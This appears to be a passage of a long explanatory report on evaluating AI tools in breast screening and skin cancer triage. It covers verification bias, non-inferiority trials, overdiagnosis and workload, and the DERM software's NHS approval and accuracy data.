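An automated system that outperforms American readers may not outperform readers in other countries. Freeman and colleagues report false-alarm rates of about 11% for screening in the US, 3% in the UK and 2% in Denmark.

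The review found 12 studies, covering 131,822 women, and none was prospective. In all five small laboratory studies, with 1,086 women in total, the machine or a radiologist using it was more accurate than a radiologist working alone. Three much larger studies, with 79,910 women in total, used the original clinical decisions for comparison. Of the 36 systems in these studies, 34 were less accurate than a single radiologist, and all 36 were less accurate than two radiologists who had settled their disagreements.

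Most of the systems behind the 34 out of 36 figure came from one competition, the DREAM challenge, so the figure is less damning than it looks. The challenge tested 31 entries on mammograms from 68,008 Swedish women. At the same sensitivity as the two-radiologist consensus, the winning entry had a specificity of 81%, against 98.5% for the radiologists. That means about 188 false alarms per 1,000 healthy women instead of 15. Commercial products did better. Another Swedish study tested three, and the best had a sensitivity of 81.9%, compared with 77.4% for the first reader at the same specificity. The other two reached only about 67%.

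Archived screening exams can't show how clinicians would behave when using a machine. In a simulation, the DREAM researchers combined eight entries with the first reader's recorded decisions, and specificity rose to 98.5%, from 96.7% for the reader alone. Freeman and colleagues excluded such simulations because they can't show how a radiologist would settle a real disagreement with a machine.

The original readers also decided who had a biopsy. If the machine flags a woman whom they cleared, the archive contains no test to show whether the machine or the readers were right. Unless a cancer was found during follow-up, the study counts the flag as a false alarm, even if she had one.

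### When only some people have a biopsy

This problem is called partial verification: investigators know the truth for only some of the people tested, and the test result affects who they are. In the example of 1,000 referred lesions, the reader flagged 57 of 60 cancers and raised 282 false alarms. Suppose that doctors biopsy all 57 flagged cancers, 40% of the false alarms, and a random 5% of the cleared lesions. On average, the biopsies then look like this:

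| | Biopsy shows cancer | Biopsy shows no cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 57 | 113 |
| Cleared | 0.15 | 33 |

The 0.15 is 5% of the three missed cancers. An investigator who uses only these biopsies gets a sensitivity of 99.7% (57 out of 57.15) and a specificity of about 23% (33 out of 146), while the true values are 95% and 70%. Cleared lesions make up two-thirds of the total but only a sixth of the biopsies, so the calculation leaves out most of the reader's misses and correct clearances.

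A statistical correction by Begg and Greenes scales up the biopsy results from each group of patients to the group's full size. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with 500 hypothetical patients. Of the 100 with an abnormal scan, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with a normal scan, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. The biopsies alone give a sensitivity of 91% (50 of 55) and a specificity of 58% (35 of 60). After scaling, the abnormal group has about 67 cancers and the normal group has 50. The corrected sensitivity is 57% and the corrected specificity is 91%, so the scan misses more cancers and raises fewer false alarms than it appeared to from the biopsies alone.

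The correction assumes that the patients who had a biopsy are typical of others with the same test result. It also requires the biopsies to find enough missed cancers, because when there are few, each one changes the estimate substantially. If the 40 biopsies after a normal scan had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%; with one it would be 87%, and with none 100%. Cronin and Vickers re-examined a study of a cervical screening test in which the corrected sensitivity would have fallen from 100% to 70% if one woman who tested negative had turned out to have disease.

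The same thing happens with the 1,000 lesions, where the true sensitivity is 95%. There is about an 86% chance that the 33 biopsies of cleared lesions include none of the three missed cancers, which makes the estimated sensitivity 100%. If they include one, scaling up gives about 20 missed cancers, and the estimate drops to 74%.

A better remedy is to follow up everyone who was tested. Investigators can link them to a cancer registry, a database of the cancers diagnosed in a region, which also includes patients diagnosed at another hospital. If the three missed cancers appear there within two years, sensitivity returns to 57 out of 60. The 169 people who had a false alarm but no biopsy count as cancer-free if no cancer follows, and specificity returns to 70%. Waugh, Evans and colleagues (2023), in *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms*,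 used a similar approach in Australia, counting cancers found at the first screening round, interval cancers, and cancers found at the next round two years later.

The length of follow-up is a compromise. A short follow-up misses slow-growing cancers, while a long one counts cancers that grew after the image as the reader's errors. Seven of the 12 studies in the 2021 review followed cleared women for less than two years. Follow-up is also a different kind of test from a biopsy, and *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better test for positive results than for negative ones inflates both sensitivity and specificity.

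### Paired studies and randomised trials

In a paired prospective study, the machine and the clinicians assess the same new patients, and anyone flagged by either can have further tests. This avoids the main weakness of an archive, which lacks those test results for patients whom only the machine flagged.

Pairing also makes sensitivities easier to compare, because the total number of cancers doesn't need to be known. Suppose that the machine finds 57 cancers and the clinician 55 in the same group. Neither sensitivity is known, because nobody knows how many cancers both missed, but both are fractions of the same total, so their ratio is 57 to 55.

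Dembrower and colleagues compared one radiologist plus an automated system with two radiologists in a study of 55,581 women in Stockholm. According to HealthDay (2023), the radiologist plus the system was non-inferior at finding cancer within three months of the mammogram. But because every woman had the benefit of both radiologists and the system, the study couldn't show whether removing one radiologist would have led to more interval cancers.

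A randomised trial can show whether a new way of reading images changes the number of cancers found or people recalled, because chance decides whether a person's images are read the new way or the old way. The two groups start out alike apart from chance differences, so a later difference in either number comes from how the images were read. The Swedish trial MASAI had this design, and Lång, Josefsson and colleagues reported its early safety results in *Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI)*. In the German *PRAIM Studie*, by contrast, radiologists chose whether to use the machine for each examination, so they may have used it more for some kinds of case than others.

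Trials measure how clinicians and software perform together, including any change in how carefully clinicians read when they know software is involved. Health services need to know this, but a good result can't be credited to the software alone. A trial of one version of the software in a country with double reading also doesn't show what would happen with another version or a single reader.

Even large trials have trouble detecting changes in rare outcomes. In the English data on about 1.07 million women, symptoms revealed 1.9 cancers per 1,000 women within three years of a mammogram. A trial with 50,000 women in each group could therefore expect about 96 such cancers per group. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of 27 between the groups, so the trial might not detect a 20% rise, which is about 19 cancers.

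The evidence on automated assessment in breast screening has improved a great deal since 2021. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) describes a move from proof of concept to randomised evaluation within a decade. *Performance of artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening programmes* (2025) reviewed 31 studies with more than two million examinations, including randomised trials and paired prospective studies. It judged current systems broadly comparable to radiologists and supported using them as a second reader or to sort cases, roles for which Freeman and colleagues' 2021 review had found no prospective evidence. Freeman and colleagues also concluded that machines weren't specific enough to replace double reading by radiologists. The 2025 review doesn't overturn that conclusion, because it calls for more evidence before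 a machine reads alone. Several of the major newer studies also have incomplete counts of interval cancers.

### Non-inferiority and its margin

A health service may want a machine because it saves work, even if it finds no extra cancers. The trial then has to show that the machine isn't much worse. Researchers define "much worse" before the trial by setting a margin, the largest loss they would accept. Afterwards, they calculate a confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data. The machine is non-inferior if the whole interval is better than the margin.

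Suppose that standard reading finds 300 cancers among 50,000 women, and reading with a machine finds 294 among another 50,000. The ratio is 0.98, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.83 to 1.15. If the margin allows a loss of up to 20%, or 60 of the 300 cancers, the interval only has to stay above 0.80, and the machine counts as non-inferior. If the margin allows a loss of only 10%, the machine fails on the same data, because a loss of up to 17% is still plausible. A finding of "non-inferior" therefore depends on the margin as well as the data.

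Overlapping confidence intervals do not show that two methods are equivalent, and neither does a test that finds no significant difference, though researchers sometimes claim equivalence on these grounds. In the Swedish study of three commercial products, the best product had a sensitivity of 81.9% (interval 78.9% to 84.6%), and the two-radiologist consensus had a sensitivity of 85.0% (82.2% to 87.5%). The intervals overlap and the difference was not statistically significant, but the product found 605 cancers and the radiologists found 628. Smaller studies have wider intervals, which overlap more easily, so relying on overlap makes equivalence easier to claim from weaker studies.

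Intervals can also overlap when there is a real difference. If one method finds 300 cancers and another finds 360 in separate groups of 50,000, the intervals are about 266 to 334 and 323 to 397. They overlap slightly, but the interval for the difference is about 10 to 110 extra cancers, which excludes zero. Researchers should therefore calculate the interval for the difference.

### Why finding more cancers isn't always better

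Trials often report the detection rate, the number of cancers found per 1,000 people screened, because it is available within months. In the MASAI trial, it was 6.4 with AI and 5.0 without. But a higher rate is useful only if some of the additional cancers would otherwise have caused harm.

Autopsy studies cited by Freeman and colleagues suggest that about 40 in 1,000 women die with a breast cancer that didn't kill them, while a round of screening finds six to eight cancers per 1,000 women. A more sensitive machine could therefore raise its detection rate considerably by finding cancers that would never have caused harm. Estimates of how many screen-detected breast cancers are already overdiagnosed range from 1% to 54%.

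The kind of cancer a machine finds gives some indication of the risk of overdiagnosis. Microcalcifications are more often than masses a sign of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts, and its low-grade cases are more likely to be overdiagnosed. In one small laboratory study, machine assistance raised detection of microcalcifications by 20 percentage points and of masses by 9. By contrast, the best commercial product in the Swedish study found more invasive cancers and fewer in situ cancers than either radiologist did, so the risk of overdiagnosis may differ between products.

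A fall in interval cancers, those that appear between screens, would be much stronger evidence of benefit than a rise in sensitivity. Screening didn't find these cancers, so it can't have overdiagnosed them, and on average they have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening. Suppose the old method finds six cancers per 1,000 women and leaves two interval cancers, while a new one finds seven and also leaves two. Sensitivity rises from 75% to 78%, but the number of interval cancers doesn't change. The extra cancer may have been harmless, or it may have been a slow-growing one that the next round would have found anyway.

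### How much work a machine saves

Throughput depends on the number of clinician readings per 1,000 people and on the work that each flag creates. Here are the readings needed for 100,000 women's mammograms, before any disagreements:

| Arrangement | Clinician readings | Per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|
| Two clinicians read everyone | 200,000 | 2,000 |
| A machine replaces one of the two | 100,000 | 1,000 |
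| One clinician reads 90%, two read the other 10% | 110,000 | 1,100 |
| The machine clears half, one clinician reads the rest | 50,000 | 500 |

These arrangements cut the number of readings by 50%, 45% and 75% compared with double reading. In the 2025 review, systems that sort women by risk cut it by about 40% to 90%. The time saved is likely to be smaller where the machine removes mainly easy cases, because clinicians already read those fastest.

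Clearing half of the women can also lead to missed cancers. In three archive studies in the 2021 review, machines screened out 53%, 45% and 50% of women, along with 10%, 4% and none of the cancers that radiologists had found. If radiologists would find 700 cancers among the 100,000 women, the machines would screen out 70, 28 or none of them at those rates. Researchers had mostly picked the thresholds after trying several on the same data. In the one study where researchers fixed the threshold beforehand, the machine screened out about 72% of women and 11.5% of the cancers.

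Disagreements between readers add further readings. In the English trial of reading order, the two readers disagreed about 3.5% of women. Per 100,000 women, that would mean 3,500 extra readings if one person settles each case, or 10,500 if a panel of three does. A machine that raises many false alarms would add more. The winning DREAM entry, set to match the first reader's sensitivity, flagged 12% of healthy women, so using it as one of the two readers could cause around 12,000 disagreements. Clinicians would still do far fewer readings than if two of them assessed every woman, provided the people settling the disagreements dismissed most of the false alarms.

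Extra recalls can use up the time saved by replacing one reader. At the English average of 69 seconds a reading, that saving is about 1,900 hours per 100,000 women. Each percentage-point rise in the recall rate brings back another 1,000 women for more images, an examination and perhaps a biopsy. If that takes half an hour of clinician time per woman, each point adds 500 hours, and a rise of four points would cancel the saving. The clinic would also need more appointments, which may be harder to find than reading time.

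Many services have only one reader per case, so a machine cannot replace a second reader. In the US, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so screening 100,000 women takes 100,000 readings. A machine that assists the radiologist doesn't change that number, and one that acts as an additional reader creates disagreements that someone has to resolve. Similarly, in a skin service where one dermatologist assesses each lesion, a machine reduces the number of readings only if it clears some lesions without a dermatologist.

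## Skin lesions: the evidence for discharge with and without a clinician

Since 2025, English hospitals have been allowed to use DERM to judge skin lesions benign without a dermatologist, mainly because dermatologists are scarce. The English health service had 659 consultant dermatologists and 159 full-time vacancies, according to a 2021 report cited by NICE. According to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*, GPs referred more than 650,000 people to the urgent skin cancer pathway in 2023/24. For 120,000 people, it took longer than the standard 28 days to diagnose cancer or rule it out.

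### From referral to discharge

After the GP's referral, the patient goes to a teledermatology hub. A photographer or healthcare assistant records the patient's medical history, asks for consent, and uses a smartphone to photograph each lesion with and without a dermoscopic lens.

The same member of staff checks whether DERM can assess the lesion. Thomas and colleagues list several exclusions, including patients under 18, open ulcers, lesions more than 15 mm across, and lesions behind hair, tattoos or scars. DERM also can't assess lesions under a nail, on the palms, soles or genitals, or where a doctor has already taken a biopsy. A dermatologist assesses these cases instead. In Birmingham and West Suffolk, this happened in about a quarter of cases (3,575 of 14,500). The most common reasons were that the lesion was too large (786 cases) or ulcerated (693), but in 651 cases the reason was a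 network problem, poor image quality or failure to get a dermoscopic image.

If the lesion is eligible, DERM scores it for each type on its list. It then reports the most serious type whose score exceeds its threshold, even if another type is much more likely.

DERM labels each lesion as melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma, basal cell carcinoma, one of three pre-cancerous or atypical conditions, or benign. If it labels all of a patient's lesions benign, the patient can leave the urgent pathway with written advice to watch the lesions and come back if any of them change. If any lesion has another label, an NHS dermatologist looks at the photographs and history and decides whether to discharge the patient, see them in person or arrange a biopsy.

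At the first two hospitals, a dermatologist working with Skin Analytics reviewed the benign cases within 48 hours and could overturn the decision to discharge. This reviewer saw the smartphone pictures but not the images, taken with a better camera, that hospital dermatologists had for some patients.

### NICE's conditional approval

In May 2025, NICE recommended DERM for use in the health service for three years while hospitals and DERM's maker, Skin Analytics, collect more evidence. DERM needs regulatory approval, including a pass in NHS England's assessment of digital products, and Skin Analytics must confirm every year that the evidence collection is on track. To reduce the risk of missed cancers, NICE asks for regular monitoring of accuracy and for clinician review of everyone with black or brown skin. Review of other patients is optional. After three years, NICE will decide whether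 hospitals can adopt DERM routinely.

NICE's draft guidance had been more cautious, recommending only further research. After formal complaints that NICE had breached its own process, a panel examined whether its committee had properly considered patients' experiences, the likely benefits, and whether precautions could make DERM safe enough to use in the meantime. NHS England describes the final guidance as a "use and learn" approach.

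In March 2026, NICE updated the list of evidence it wants and revised the passage on accuracy in black and brown skin after feedback from clinical practice. It also renumbered the guidance but did not change the recommendations.

NHS England suggests that a hospital consider starting with clinician review and moving to autonomous use "once there is local confidence in implementation practices". It doesn't say how many cases a hospital should review first.

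DERM's promised benefit is large, though some accounts exaggerate it. Pulse's *AI skin cancer triage given conditional green light by NICE* quoted a NICE director as saying that DERM could halve referrals to dermatologists within the urgent pathway, but the analysis behind this claim covered only eligible lesions. If a quarter of lesions are ineligible and DERM halves referrals for the rest, total referrals fall by about 38%. NHS England expects DERM to discharge around 30% of cases.

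The lay members of NICE's committee preferred face-to-face appointments, which they considered more thorough. They worried about using AI without clinician review because a missed skin cancer can kill. They also thought some patients wouldn't trust a machine's all-clear and would go back to their GP, which would use up some of the time saved.

Clinical experts and other stakeholders replied that patients should get clear information about DERM's accuracy and the waiting times, and then choose whether to accept its use. This addresses distrust, but it does not protect a patient who trusts DERM and has a cancer it missed. The committee answered that concern by pointing to the precautions and to evidence suggesting that DERM would miss no more cancers than a dermatologist.

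Dermatologists objected that DERM recognises only six kinds of benign lesion, while a dermatologist can diagnose many other conditions and start treatment at the same appointment. Someone with a painful skin condition that isn't cancer may therefore move from the urgent queue to the routine one and still take up a dermatologist's time. The committee had no data on this and asked for evidence on both queues. The experts also said that a dermatologist who examines the whole body may find a cancer the GP didn't notice, but they conceded that dermatologists now rarely have time to do this.

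Staff who had used DERM were more favourable. Most of the 18 healthcare professionals interviewed at four hospital trusts accepted it and were willing to drop clinician review eventually if the data supported this. Some worried that DERM labelled too many low-risk lesions as dangerous, which could lead to more biopsies.

### The first two hospitals

The results from Birmingham and West Suffolk are valuable because a dermatologist reviewed every case that DERM would have discharged. They cover versions A and B of the software.

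| | Labelled benign, of cases assessed | Cases reviewed | Discharges overturned | Cancers among those overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birmingham, version A | 26.8% | 1,393 | 502 | 11 |
| West Suffolk, version A | 17.8% | 168 | 81 | 1 |
| Birmingham, version B | 41.2% | 1,486 | 588 | 0 |
| West Suffolk, version B | 25.4% | 297 | 146 | 0 |

Thomas and colleagues, some of whom worked for Skin Analytics, concluded that there was enough evidence to remove clinician review for low-risk lesions. With version B, reviewers overturned 734 discharges and found no cancers.

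The reviewers were probably too cautious in overturning many of these discharges. Across both versions, they sent 1,317 patients on to hospital dermatologists, who discharged 476 of them. But some of the others needed to stay on the pathway. In Birmingham, version B labelled 97 pre-cancerous or atypical lesions as benign, so counting only the cancers understates what the reviewers achieved.

DERM has no separate category for rare skin cancers, but it still labelled 16 of 19 as melanoma or squamous cell carcinoma. The three it labelled benign were a lymphoma and two deposits of melanoma beneath normal-looking skin, which a panel later judged unsuitable for the service.

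Anderson, Lo and Guitera also objected that the paper didn't explain why DERM hadn't assessed a quarter of the cases, which might have included the most ambiguous ones. Thomas and colleagues responded with the breakdown of exclusions given above and argued that every medical device has limits on its use. This is a good answer on safety, because a dermatologist sees the excluded patients, but the exclusions mean that DERM's sensitivity applies only to the lesions it can assess.

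The second criticism was that the specificity figures for benign lesions left out atypical moles, which are among the hardest to tell from melanoma. In Birmingham, Version B labelled only 78 of 193 atypical moles (40.4%) as non-malignant. Thomas and colleagues replied that the hospitals had chosen to keep these patients on the urgent pathway, and that even pathologists disagree about such moles.

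The missing biopsy results remain the most serious problem. Confirmed cancers fell between the two versions in West Suffolk as well as Birmingham, from 15.5% of cases to 9.7%. Thomas and colleagues are reassured by the first period, when follow-up was more complete and sensitivity was also high. But that period used version A, so its results can't show that version B is safe to use alone. Reviewers also found 12 cancers among the cases version A would have discharged.

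Thomas and colleagues also report that no patient discharged under either version had come back with cancer in the same lesion. Version B had been in use for only about six months by then. More importantly, every discharged patient had passed clinician review, so this result is evidence for DERM combined with dermatologist review.

### DERM against dermatologists

Two prospective studies compared DERM with dermatologists on the same lesions. *Effectiveness of an image analyzing AI-based Digital Health Technology* (Marsden, Morgan and colleagues, 2023) reports DERM-003, which compared DERM with clinicians, mostly consultants, who saw patients face to face in four NHS trusts. *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Marsden, Kemos and colleagues, 2024) reports DERM-005, which compared it with remote dermatologists at one London trust. In both studies, the clinicians decided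 without seeing DERM's output. Skin Analytics employees helped write both papers.

| | Sensitivity for cancer | Specificity for cancer |
|---|---|---|
| DERM-003: DERM, iPhone 6S | 95.7% | 41.6% |
| DERM-003: clinicians, face to face | 93.8% | 77.4% |
| DERM-005: DERM, trial thresholds | 91.0% | 83.2% |
| DERM-005: DERM, thresholds used in hospitals | 94.0% | 73.3% |
| DERM-005: dermatologists, remote | 97.0% | 71.9% |

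DERM-003 analysed 585 lesions that a dermatologist had already found suspicious, about 44% of which were cancer. DERM missed both of the study's main targets, an area under the ROC curve above 0.9 for squamous cell carcinoma and for basal cell carcinoma. On biopsied lesions, its areas were between 0.85 and 0.90, depending on the type of cancer and the phone used. The researchers had expected 0.98 because of earlier laboratory results. The clinicians did worse than DERM on squamous cell carcinoma, with an area of 0.74, but they raised far fewer false alarms overall. They also sent the cancers for biopsy even when they had suspected a different diagnosis.

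The researchers also photographed the lesions with two iPhones and a Samsung phone. DERM gave the same label to both iPhone pictures for only 73% of lesions, and agreement between either iPhone and the Samsung was about 60%. Its ability to detect cancer barely changed from phone to phone, but its specificity ranged from 41.6% to 54.5%. Replacing a hospital's phones could therefore noticeably change how many patients DERM discharges, which is why Skin Analytics approves particular combinations of phone and lens.

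DERM-005 is closer to ordinary practice because most of its patients hadn't yet seen a dermatologist. It included 789 lesions, 67 of them cancerous. In the main result, DERM correctly cleared more harmless lesions than the remote dermatologists did. However, the researchers had set DERM's thresholds for a sensitivity of about 91%, which they expected of dermatologists based on earlier publications. The dermatologists in the study reached 97%, so DERM's advantage in specificity came partly from missing more cancers. With the thresholds hospitals were using, the advantage shrank, with a specificity of 73.3% for DERM and 71.9% for the dermatologists.

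At those thresholds, DERM missed four cancers and the dermatologists missed two. All four that DERM missed were basal cell carcinomas, which grow slowly and rarely spread. DERM correctly labelled a melanoma that the remote dermatologist had mistaken for a damaged growth of blood vessels.

The dermatologists caught two more cancers than DERM, but this lead is uncertain because of partial verification. They discharged 35 lesions that DERM flagged as cancer at those thresholds, and nobody followed these up. If two of the 35 were cancer, DERM and the dermatologists would have had the same sensitivity, 94.2%.

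NICE noted that the confidence intervals overlapped in both studies and found no evidence that DERM was less sensitive than dermatologists, but acknowledged that neither study had tested for equivalence. DERM-005 was very unlikely to establish equivalence with only 67 cancers, and its confidence interval for DERM's sensitivity ran from 84.7% to 98.1%. The company's hospital data are much larger, with 27,747 lesions suitable for calculating sensitivity. They show a sensitivity of 97% for all skin cancers and 95% for melanoma, but include no dermatologists' readings for comparison.

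The case for DERM also depends on how well remote dermatologists do in an ordinary service. In *Teledermatology vs. Face-to-Face Dermatology for the Diagnosis of Melanoma*, López-Pardo Rico, Ginarte Val and colleagues (2025) found ten studies of accuracy, with sensitivities from 6.8%, for an automated phone app, to 100%. When clinicians assessed dermoscopic images, sensitivity for melanoma ranged from 75% to 100%. Without dermoscopy, it ranged from 67% to 98%, and the clinician with 98% had a specificity of only 30%.

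NICE reports estimates of teledermatology's specificity from 35% to 84.3%, and this variation affects the cost comparison. A hospital can save money with DERM if its remote dermatologists refer most harmless lesions for further assessment, but it would save much less if they already discharge five out of six.

### The Salford audit

In *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues (2026) followed the first 1,230 lesions that DERM assessed at their dermatology department in Salford, over three months from November 2024. The audit is useful partly because it came from the hospital rather than from DERM's manufacturer.

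Of the 1,230 lesions, 711 went straight to a face-to-face appointment. A dermatologist reviewed the other 519 remotely, including 208 whose images weren't good enough for DERM. That left 311 for which DERM had suggested a diagnosis. The reviewer discharged 231 of these and sent 80 for an appointment, 35 of which led to biopsies. Four lesions that DERM had labelled benign turned out to be cancer (one squamous cell carcinoma and three basal cell carcinomas), and those four patients would have been sent home if no clinician had reviewed their cases.

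Earnshaw and colleagues then compared DERM with the face-to-face dermatologists on lesions that had a biopsy:

| | DERM | Dermatologists |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for cancer | 95.3% | 88.5% |
| Specificity for cancer | 21% | 61% |
| Exact diagnosis correct | 28.6% | 61.6% |

The first two rows cover 353 lesions and the last covers 318. DERM's higher sensitivity doesn't show that it would miss fewer cancers than a dermatologist, because the researchers scored a dermatologist as wrong if the first diagnosis on the biopsy request wasn't cancer. The dermatologist had still been suspicious enough to order the biopsy, so the patient got the right care.

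Partial verification also favoured DERM. Most of the biopsied lesions had reached the dermatologist because DERM had flagged them, so its sensitivity among them was almost certain to be high. The dermatologists could also see DERM's label, so their diagnoses weren't independent of it. The specificities are equally hard to apply elsewhere.

The comparison shows how much a dermatologist can rely on DERM's label when diagnosing a suspicious lesion. DERM named the exact diagnosis in 28.6% of cases, not much more often than the GPs (22.5%). Its low rate is partly deliberate, since the software reports the most serious plausible type. But a dermatologist who reads "melanoma" on the screen may give the label too much weight, which is automation bias. Earnshaw and colleagues suggest that DERM should report only "malignant", "premalignant" or "benign".

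DERM labelled three cancers, including an invasive melanoma, as actinic keratosis, a rough patch of sun damage that can become cancer. In Salford, these patients had an appointment anyway, but a hospital that moved everyone with this label to a routine waiting list would have delayed these three diagnoses.

The four cancers among the benign cases are the strongest evidence in the audit, because they don't depend on the biopsy comparison. They make up 1.3% of the 311 cases, but with so few cancers, the true rate could be from about 0.4% to 3.3%. Earnshaw and colleagues reasonably conclude that it may be premature to abolish human review, though the result comes from three months at one hospital.

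### Prospective studies of melanoma

*Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics* (Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues, *JAMA Dermatology*, 2026) pooled 11 prospective studies of dermoscopy. Each study had to include at least 20 confirmed melanomas, more than either DERM-003 or DERM-005 had. Nine studies provided results for dermatologists and five for AI alone. AI had an average sensitivity of 80.9% and specificity of 75.6%, compared with 78.6% and 75.3% for dermatologists.

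These averages are close, but the AI figure combines very different products, with sensitivity ranging from 16.4% to 100%. Four of the ten AI results came from DERM in Birmingham and West Suffolk and averaged 98%, while the other six averaged about 70%. A hospital therefore can't assume that another skin classifier will perform as well as DERM did. The DERM results also included no dermatologists for comparison.

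Only three studies in the analysis compared AI directly with dermatologists. In all three, AI had higher specificity and somewhat lower sensitivity. In one, AI caught 81.6% of melanomas and correctly cleared 88.9% of other lesions, while dermatologists caught 84.2% and cleared 72.1%. Higher specificity might help to avoid needless biopsies, but high sensitivity matters more if a machine is to discharge patients alone.

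Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues rated the risk of bias as high in two main areas. Nine of the 11 studies admitted only lesions that were pigmented, mole-like or already suspected of being melanoma, so they left out many of the harmless lesions that a clinic sees. Nine also classified lesions only as melanoma or not, although a clinic has to recognise other cancers too. In nine studies, it was unclear whether the pathologists knew the dermatologist's diagnosis when they examined the biopsy. The analysis supports further trials of AI for melanoma, but it provides little support for discharge without a clinician. Only one of the included studies tested dermatologists working with AI, and they reached a sensitivity of 91.9%.

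### What clinician review costs per extra cancer

The group that assessed the evidence for NICE estimated that if DERM's sensitivity is 95%, clinician review would raise it to about 98%. If DERM alone assessed 10,000 lesions, of which 600 (6%) were cancer, it would flag 570 of the cancers and miss 30. At 98% sensitivity, DERM and the reviewer together would find 588, so the reviewer would catch 18 of the 30 cancers DERM missed and miss the other 12.

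To find those 18 cancers, the reviewer has to look at every lesion that DERM clears. Skin Analytics' economic model used a specificity of 42%, so DERM clears 3,948 of the 9,400 harmless lesions. Adding the 30 missed cancers gives 3,978 reviews, or 221 for each extra cancer found. At a specificity of 70%, there would be 6,610 reviews, or 367 for each. Higher specificity therefore saves more work when DERM operates alone, but it increases the number of reviews needed to find each missed cancer.

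Skin Analytics charges £17 for a review by its own dermatologist, on top of £30 for the DERM assessment. The review fees come to about £3,800 per extra cancer at the lower specificity and £6,200 at the higher one.

The discharges that reviewers overturn cost much more. In Birmingham and West Suffolk, reviewers overturned between about 40% and 50% of discharges in most of the groups. Each of those patients then needs an assessment by a hospital dermatologist, which the DERM-005 researchers priced at £115.44 for a remote one. Treating each lesion as a separate case gives these totals:

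| | 42% specificity | 70% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 3,978 | 6,610 |
| Reviews per extra cancer | 221 | 367 |
| Review fees per extra cancer | £3,757 | £6,243 |
| Discharges overturned | 1,591–1,989 | 2,644–3,305 |
| Fees and remote assessments per extra cancer | £14,000–£16,500 | £23,200–£27,400 |

These totals leave out later appointments. In Birmingham, hospital dermatologists kept about 60% of the patients whose discharge was overturned on the pathway. If each patient they kept needed one face-to-face appointment at £163.41, the cost per extra cancer would rise to between £22,600 and £27,300 at the lower specificity, and between £37,600 and £45,400 at the higher one, and biopsies would increase it further.

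These costs are all relative to letting DERM discharge patients without clinician review. DERM with clinician review may still cost less than having a dermatologist assess every patient without DERM. Some of the spending also pays for finding pre-cancers, which is given no value in the calculation.

Version B's specificity was between the two in the table. In Birmingham, it labelled 59% of the lesions that weren't cancer as benign. The 70.1% to 73.4% that NICE quotes from the same study applies only to lesions that weren't cancerous, pre-cancerous or atypical.

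The number of cancers that review finds is much less certain. Reviewers found one in every 78 cases in Salford and one in every 130 with version A, but none in 1,783 cases with version B. At NICE's estimated rate of one in 221, they would have found about eight. Either version B missed far fewer cancers than the estimate assumes, or some were still waiting for a biopsy result. Together, the reviews found 16 cancers in 3,655 cases, or one in 228. This is close to NICE's estimate, but the rate varied widely between versions and hospitals.

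The type of cancer also matters. In Salford, only one of the four cancers the reviewer caught was a squamous cell carcinoma, and none was a melanoma. If a quarter of the 18 extra cancers were of these more dangerous types, the review fees alone would be about £15,000 for each dangerous cancer at the lower specificity. The estimate of a quarter is based on only four lesions, so it could easily be wrong.

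For a service short of dermatologists, time may matter more than money. The DERM-005 researchers allowed 10 minutes of specialist time for a remote assessment. If a clinician review takes as long, finding each extra cancer requires about 37 hours of review time at the lower specificity and 61 at the higher one, excluding any further work on the overturned discharges. Some of that time would otherwise go to patients on the routine waiting list, where dermatologists find about a quarter of melanomas, according to Thomas and colleagues.

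The plan to review cases until a hospital feels confident also has a weakness. At the estimated rate of one in 221, a hospital that reviewed 311 cases, as Salford did in three months, would expect to find only about 1.4 cancers. It would have about a 24% chance of finding none, even if DERM was missing cancers at exactly that rate. Hospitals would do better to pool their results for each version of the software before any of them drops clinician review.

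### Black and brown skin

NHS England wants clinician review for patients with black or brown skin throughout the three-year period, even in hospitals that otherwise use DERM autonomously. It says that DERM has performed similarly in these patients and in the wider population, but that few of the cases so far have involved patients with black or brown skin.

The published data contain almost no cancers in people with dark skin. Researchers usually record skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (very pale) to VI (very dark). In Birmingham and West Suffolk, only 94 lesions on skin of types V and VI had a final diagnosis, and one was a confirmed cancer. DERM flagged it, which gives a sensitivity of 100%, but a single case is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 2.5%. Staff hadn't recorded skin type for 63% of the Birmingham lesions that version A assessed. Neither DERM-003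 nor DERM-005 found any cancers in patients with skin of types V and VI.

The main reason for the shortage is that skin cancer is rare in people with dark skin. Fewer than 0.5% of UK skin cancer diagnoses are in Black and Asian people, according to figures that stakeholders gave NICE. To show with reasonable confidence that sensitivity is above 90%, researchers would need about 30 cancers in this group with none missed. To find 30, they would have to collect at least 6,000 skin cancers, which would take at least 100,000 urgent referrals if 6% of referrals turn out to be skin cancer. A study of that size would be feasible for a national programme but too large for a single hospital.

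DERM's exclusions make data on people with dark skin even scarcer. When they develop melanoma, it is most likely to be on the palms, on the soles or under the nails, where DERM can't assess it. Patients with lesions in these places go straight to a dermatologist, so DERM can't mistakenly discharge them, but they also don't benefit from its speed.

Clinician review is a sensible precaution for patients with black or brown skin, but it may protect them less than it protects others. NICE says that skin cancer is harder to detect accurately in these patients, and Skin Analytics argues that clinicians are less accurate too. The company says that GPs more often send people from Black and Asian groups to the routine waiting list, where they may wait up to 12 months. Patients on that list are not assessed by DERM or its reviewer.

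## Breast screening: trials in which a machine replaces readings

European guidelines recommend double reading of screening mammograms, but several countries struggle to find enough radiologists for it, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. Most of the effort goes into confirming that women are healthy. Vara, a Berlin company that sells breast screening software, estimates that about 97% of screening mammograms are normal.

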